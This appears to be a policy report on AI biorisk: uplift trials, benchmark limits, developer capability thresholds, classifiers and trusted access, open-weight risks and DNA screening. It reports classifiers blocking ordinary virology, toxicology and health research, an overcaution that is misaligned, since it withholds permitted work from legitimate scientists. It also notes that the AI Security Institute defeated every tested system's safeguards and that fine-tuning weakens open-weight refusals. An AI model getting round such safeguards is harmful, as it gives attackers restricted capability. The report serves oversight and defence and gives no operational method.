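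It is unclear how much they would have gained. The people who chose the right pieces were probably more able in other ways too, so 41% may be too high a success rate to expect from everyone else. The internet-only group had no advice from models but assembled DNA about as often as the group with models. Wrong advice can explain why the models didn't help, but something else must have made the task hard for both groups.

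Many people also got less from the models than they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the cause. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Training people to use models better might raise uplift, though these data don't show this.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

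A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favorable to the models, but far fewer participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

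On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to o1 about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The paper gives the total for the other group as three, but its description of that group adds up to two. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the trial did not measure what participants could have done without that help.

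The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the study. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Benchmark questions seldom penalise either fault.

No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, or with trained scientists, appears to have been published by early November 2026. One reason is that such trials take a long time. The Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory, according to a post by a co-author at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench.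 The co-author argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes running such trials every six months.

### Has uplift grown along with scores?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews early trials that used written tasks, which found little evidence that models helped. RAND had 45 people with varying expertise write plans for an attack, and experts did not score the plans significantly higher when the writers had a model as well as the internet. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students and also found no significant difference. An earlier study, from 2023, concluded that models could give novices dangerous help, but it had no internet-only group for comparison.

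| Trial | Models | Participants | Work | Result with models, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Not specified | 45, mixed expertise | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 PhDs, 50 students | Written tasks | No significant difference |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 | 10 novices | Laboratory | 3 of 5 finished first time, compared with 1 of 5 |
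| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 57 novices | Benchmark tasks | About 17% correct, compared with 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | Written plans | 0.64, compared with 0.37 |

Uplift on written tasks has probably grown. The two trials from 2024 found no statistically significant uplift, while both later trials found large gains. Model scores on biology tests also rose a great deal over the same period.

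The size of the growth can't be worked out from these trials. A trial that finds "no significant difference" may still have missed a real difference, and the PhDs in OpenAI's trial scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale when they had GPT-4. Refusals may have held back some participants in the RAND study, whereas OpenAI used a research version of its model that was less likely to refuse. The later trials also used different tasks.

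The apparent size of the benefit also depends on how it is expressed. Anthropic's biologists scored 1.7 times as high with the model as without it, but treating their scores as probabilities gives an odds ratio of 3.0. Ratios also depend on the starting score. A group that scores 0.37 without a model can improve at most 2.7-fold with one, while a group that starts at 0.05 could improve 20-fold. Novices can therefore show a larger ratio than experts even when the experts end up with much better plans.

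The only two laboratory trials can't establish whether models with higher benchmark scores give users more practical help. The trials differ in their tasks, participants and models, and neither compared a weaker model with a stronger one. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so it can't show whether those who used the highest-scoring model benefited most.

### What sceptics say the tests leave out

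Epoch AI argued in June 2025 that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Like Li and colleagues, it considered low scores more informative than high ones. For instance, the practical relevance of ProtocolQA is unclear, since a real attacker could look up the correct version of the flawed procedure in each question.

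Epoch AI found that developers revealed too little about their own tests for outsiders to judge them. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic said it would treat a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible improvement is fourfold. Anthropic did not publish the scoring rules or the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold was reachable.

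Peppin and colleagues objected more broadly that information is one early part of a long process that also requires materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to use the result. They concluded at the end of 2024 that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and wanted researchers to study the whole process instead of testing only what models know.

Simple arithmetic shows why the other parts matter. If an attempt succeeds only when k separate stages all succeed, then

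P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

In a hypothetical project with three stages, planning succeeds half the time, laboratory work one time in ten, and everything else one time in ten. The chance that all three succeed is 0.5%. A model that made planning perfect would raise that to 1%, the most that better planning alone could achieve. If the model also made laboratory success 1.4 times as likely, the overall chance would be 1.4%. Real stages are not independent, because a skilled person is better at most of them, and a determined person can also try again after a failure. But the example shows why a model's planning scores can keep rising after further improvements have stopped making much difference.

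In 2024, Peppin and colleagues could still write that every study with an internet-only group had found no significant gain from models. That is no longer true for written tasks, but their point about the rest of the process still holds. Even the Active Site trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, so a large effect would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job.

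None of the trials measures motive either. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most people with the skills don't want to use them for attacks. A model that gives these skills to novices could be more worrying than the number of existing experts suggests, because some novices may have been held back only by a lack of skill.

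### Replies to the sceptics

Epoch AI thinks that critics may overstate the importance of hand skills. Expert virologists don't single them out as the main obstacle in discussions, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. The VCT was designed to test that kind of knowledge, so Epoch AI considers it more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The Active Site trial partly supports Epoch AI's view of hand skills, since novices found growing cells easier than expected. But the trial also shows the limits of the VCT. The group with models had access to o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT, yet this group completed the core sequence no more often than the other group.

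Liu and colleagues showed that a model could program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* predicts that models may later be able to run experiments and learn from the results without a person doing the physical work.

Results from realistic laboratory tasks suggest that higher benchmark scores do not yet reliably mean more practical help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in which agents designed, ran and analysed experiments with a powerful microscope. Models that were good at answering questions about the subject were not reliably good at the experiments. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models design experiments on simulated versions of real laboratories, and most of the results they receive are real data. The best model averages less than 50 out of 100. Claude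 Opus 5.5's most common experimental mistake is to accept an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

Working scientists report a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. One cause may be that models are adapted to tidy data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that many benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. To test models on this everyday work, OpenAI has built a benchmark of 100 routine tasks from raw experimental data.

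Higher benchmark scores may mean more practical help mainly for people who already have some training. A biologist is more likely than a novice to notice wrong advice, ask a good follow-up question and have the hands-on skills that a model can't supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts could use models to work in neighbouring fields that they don't know well. A virologist who is poor at programming might gain more than a novice or someone already good at both virology and programming.

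The evidence that higher benchmark scores mean more practical help is suggestive but thin. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for PhDs and by only 0.25 for students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's trial found a clear benefit for PhD-level biologists, but only on written tasks. In OpenAI's later laboratory study, scientists tested GPT-5's ideas for copying DNA, but no group worked without the model, so the study can't show how much the model sped up or improved their work.

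Trials with experts will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and, as METR notes, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Until someone runs such a trial, the best laboratory evidence will come from trials with the people least able to turn a model's answers into results.

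## How do developers limit misuse without giving up the useful capability?

Developers must decide how to release a model long before anyone can run a laboratory trial with it, so they set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which they have promised to apply stronger safeguards. The safeguards mostly leave the capability in the model and limit who can use it.

### Thresholds and the releases that prompted them

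In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections than any earlier Claude model, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its previous models were at Level 2, which meant training to refuse dangerous weapons-related requests and security against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing for Level 3 while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need it.

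Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, meaning that it might meaningfully help novices create biological agents capable of severe harm. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes a general-purpose product that combined a research tool with one that could operate websites. It could also run code and analyse a user's files, and none of these abilities is specific to biology.

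Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two capability levels Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

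| Date | Model | Decision | How sure the developer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Level 3 protections | Had not determined that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology | Had no definitive evidence |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1 | Found it hard to say with full confidence |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged below CB-2 | Had some uncertainty |

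### Why a precautionary decision is weak evidence

Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, a model needed stronger protections if it reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. The decision to apply them therefore depends on the developer's uncertainty as well as the model's capability.

Suppose a developer applies stronger safeguards when there is more than a 10% chance that a model's true capability is at or above a threshold of 100, and its best estimate for a model is 90. With a standard error of 5 and normally distributed errors, the chance is about 2%, so the model gets ordinary safeguards. With a standard error of 10, the chance is about 16%, so the model gets the stronger safeguards even though the estimate is the same. Saturated tests increase this uncertainty because they can no longer measure how far apart two strong models are.

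The timing of these decisions isn't strong evidence that dual-use capability rises with general capability either. Developers assess their new flagship models when they release them, so a threshold decision will nearly always coincide with a gain in general capability. The decisions are some evidence, since Anthropic attributes its precaution with Opus 4 to improving scores on its evaluations, but the scores themselves are better evidence.

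Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's threshold for notable capability, 0.80, on two long virology tasks (0.81 and 0.87), but scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with 0.59 for Mythos 5. Biologists who had assessed both models rated the new one as no more helpful, and sometimes less. Over the same generation, the Fable versions' scores more than doubled on a test of scientific work by AI agents, from 24.7% to 52.6%, and rose by three points on Humanity's Last Exam. General scores therefore rose without a measurable gain in virology troubleshooting this generation, although Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design and organic chemistry.

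The judgement that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 depends heavily on a small number of experts, who rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (what a world-leading expert could offer). The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. Anthropic also cites the model's shortage of original ideas, its poor strategic judgement and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would notice.

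One exercise suggests that models may help generalists perform nearly as well as specialists. Five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and an AI expert, spent 16 hours using a model to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. No team worked without the model, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the model rather than the biologists.

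### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Anybody can use Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for biology or cybersecurity, depending on the user's work.

Anthropic limits misuse of Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To train the classifier, Anthropic writes rules about which content to allow and uses them to produce training examples. It also leaves a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

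Anthropic released the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. It initially used a classifier that blocked almost all biology in Fable 5, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August, it switched to a classifier that allowed most everyday health questions and schoolwork but still restricted virology, toxicology and molecular design.

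Data filtering would have removed knowledge from every copy of the model, including any used by vaccine developers. With access restrictions, Anthropic could loosen the rules within about two months and set different limits for different users. Vetted users also keep a capability that seems valuable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that outside laboratories tested proteins designed by Mythos 5.1 to attach to 12 medical and biological targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate today of 10–15%. Anthropic chose the targets and published the results itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

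Anyone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model can still use the restricted capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, although doing so has become harder over the past two years. The difficulty depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences. A rival could also distil the model and release the distilled version without safeguards.

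Sending a request to Opus 5 may also withhold less help than it seems to. Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the VCT, three points below Mythos 5.1, and on an older version of the test it scored three points above Mythos 5. If the restriction removes much dangerous help, that must be because Opus 5 is weaker at abilities the VCT doesn't measure, such as protein design, or because its own safeguards block that help.

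For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI instead used what Teran describes as a traffic-light system, which sorts content by how dangerous it is. The system blocks red content, which directly helps with weapons and has no legitimate purpose. Yellow content could be dangerous but also has scientific uses, and the model usually gives a general answer. Green content is basic science. OpenAI also concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, so it monitors for patterns over time and can suspend accounts. This monitoring can catch a series of requests that each look innocent, but it gives little protection against someone who needs only one answer.

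### How biologists qualify for trusted access

A trusted-access programme gives approved users more detailed answers than the public gets. Anthropic was already exempting some users of Claude Opus 4 from its classifiers in May 2025. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions, which allows more detail on dual-use subjects (yellow requests in the traffic-light scheme) but still blocks help with weapons (red requests).

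OpenAI now has separate programmes for its general models and for Rosalind, its life-science model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for the general models. Applicants have to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The form also asks organisations to confirm that they have:

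- a way for staff to report misconduct;
- controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who oversees use of the programme.

They must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund.

Axios reports that OpenAI looks for legitimate research, work that improves human health, and strong security when deciding who can use Rosalind. Companies need a business agreement with OpenAI, while laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI has also extended access to selected US government and allied teams that work on public health and biodefence.

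Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic worked with the US government on access to Mythos 5.1 and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. At launch in September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it wanted to add foreign partners as quickly as possible.

These conditions mainly test whether an institution is legitimate and well run. That is more practical than inferring a scientist's purpose from a question. Anthropic's September misuse report showed that such inferences are unreliable even with full access to the conversations. But a scientist at a respected institute can also misuse a model, which is presumably why OpenAI asks about controls on insiders.

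The conditions also favour large organisations. A drug company already has a security department and lawyers to review the contract. A small public-health laboratory may have neither, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. An outbreak can also begin in a country whose scientists don't yet qualify under the rules on nationality.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

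In Anthropic's own tests, its August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The company later described the figure more narrowly, as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This matters to professional biologists because their research questions still go to an Opus model.

It is also hard to tell from a percentage reduction how often users still get blocked, since an 85% cut could take the rate from 60% to 9% or from 10% to 1.5%. The reduction has to be weighed against the harmful requests that the new classifier misses, and Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

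Averages over all users can hide how much safeguards disrupt biologists' work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If 3% of sessions had been about biology and the safeguards had interrupted every one, biologists could have found the model useless even though the overall rate would have been only 3%.

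It also matters whether the model refuses or a classifier intervenes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that test didn't include Fable's stricter classifiers. In the FUSE tests, Claude Opus models returned empty replies to as many as one in five open-ended technical questions, though the rate for everyday biology may well be lower.

Safeguards probably hinder legitimate research most in the fields closest to public health. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocks virology and toxicology will interrupt work like this unless the scientist has trusted access. In August, Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that for the time being they could use only its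 Opus models, which were not its best.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep safeguards from blocking ordinary research. It has built its own wet lab, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, and its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, considers life sciences the company's biggest opportunity by far. He says the company is "always balancing" faster drug development against the risk of misuse. Having its own scientists may help Anthropic notice when safeguards block ordinary research, but it also gives the company a stake in loosening them.

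### Why this doesn't work for open-weight models

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can have different rules because Anthropic runs both on computers it controls. Its classifiers are programs separate from the models, and its checks on users depend on accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers or account checks. If Anthropic published Fable 5.1's parameters, it would also publish Mythos 5.1's, because they are the same.

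Open-weight models keep their refusal training when users download them, but users can weaken it by training the models further. The AI Security Institute calls these models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse" and has found only limited progress in defending them. Their developers have to act before release, by keeping the most capable models private or by filtering the training data. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training, according to Axios.

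Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on closed models can help. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in practical skills, as Kimi-K3 did on biology exams, trusted access keeps a capability out of general circulation for months rather than years. Those months are still useful if governments and suppliers use them to build defences that work whichever model an attacker chooses.

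### Screening DNA orders

RAND (2026) recommends nine kinds of measures to reduce biological risk from AI, because an attacker might get around any one of them. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers and a later check stops 80% of the rest, so that 2% get past both. But the people who get past the safeguards are likely to be unusually skilled. If the later check stops only half of them, 5% get through.

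DNA-synthesis screening is one of the best-known checks outside the model. Companies that make custom DNA compare each order with sequences of concern and verify that the customer is legitimate. They do this before shipping anything, so the check applies equally to people who used an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI.

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking the US government to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, as Hindustan Times reports. Congress had not passed such a law by early November 2026. Without one, a customer turned away by one supplier can look for another that doesn't check.

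Screening works best when an order resembles a known sequence. Models can help design new sequences, so screening could become less effective as models improve. In Anthropic's test of this risk, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten targets. That suggests the model isn't reliable at the task, but Anthropic plans to retire the test because a high score may not mean a design would work in practice.

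Google DeepMind has demonstrated a possible additional safeguard, SynthID Bio, which places a hidden mark in the sequences of AI-designed proteins. The mark could help investigators identify where a protein came from, but only if the tool that designed the protein adds it.

DNA screening also doesn't help against chemical weapons. The closest equivalent is checking who buys the starting materials, which is harder to do without disrupting ordinary trade.

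### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 and describes it as the first organisation of its kind. The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

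The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These two commitments are worth less than the same amount in cash because the lab can spend the credits only on the companies' own services. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

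The UK's planned £100 million AI biosecurity lab will get trusted access to some of the models whose biology skills companies restrict for the public. This will test whether developers can direct a dual-use capability towards defence while withholding it from other users. The lab will work alongside the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and is receiving another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. A separate £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

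Earlier detection and faster vaccines would also help against natural outbreaks, so the lab could be worth its cost even if AI adds little to the risk of an attack. But they reduce harm only after an outbreak has begun, and a new vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured, which a better model can only partly speed up.
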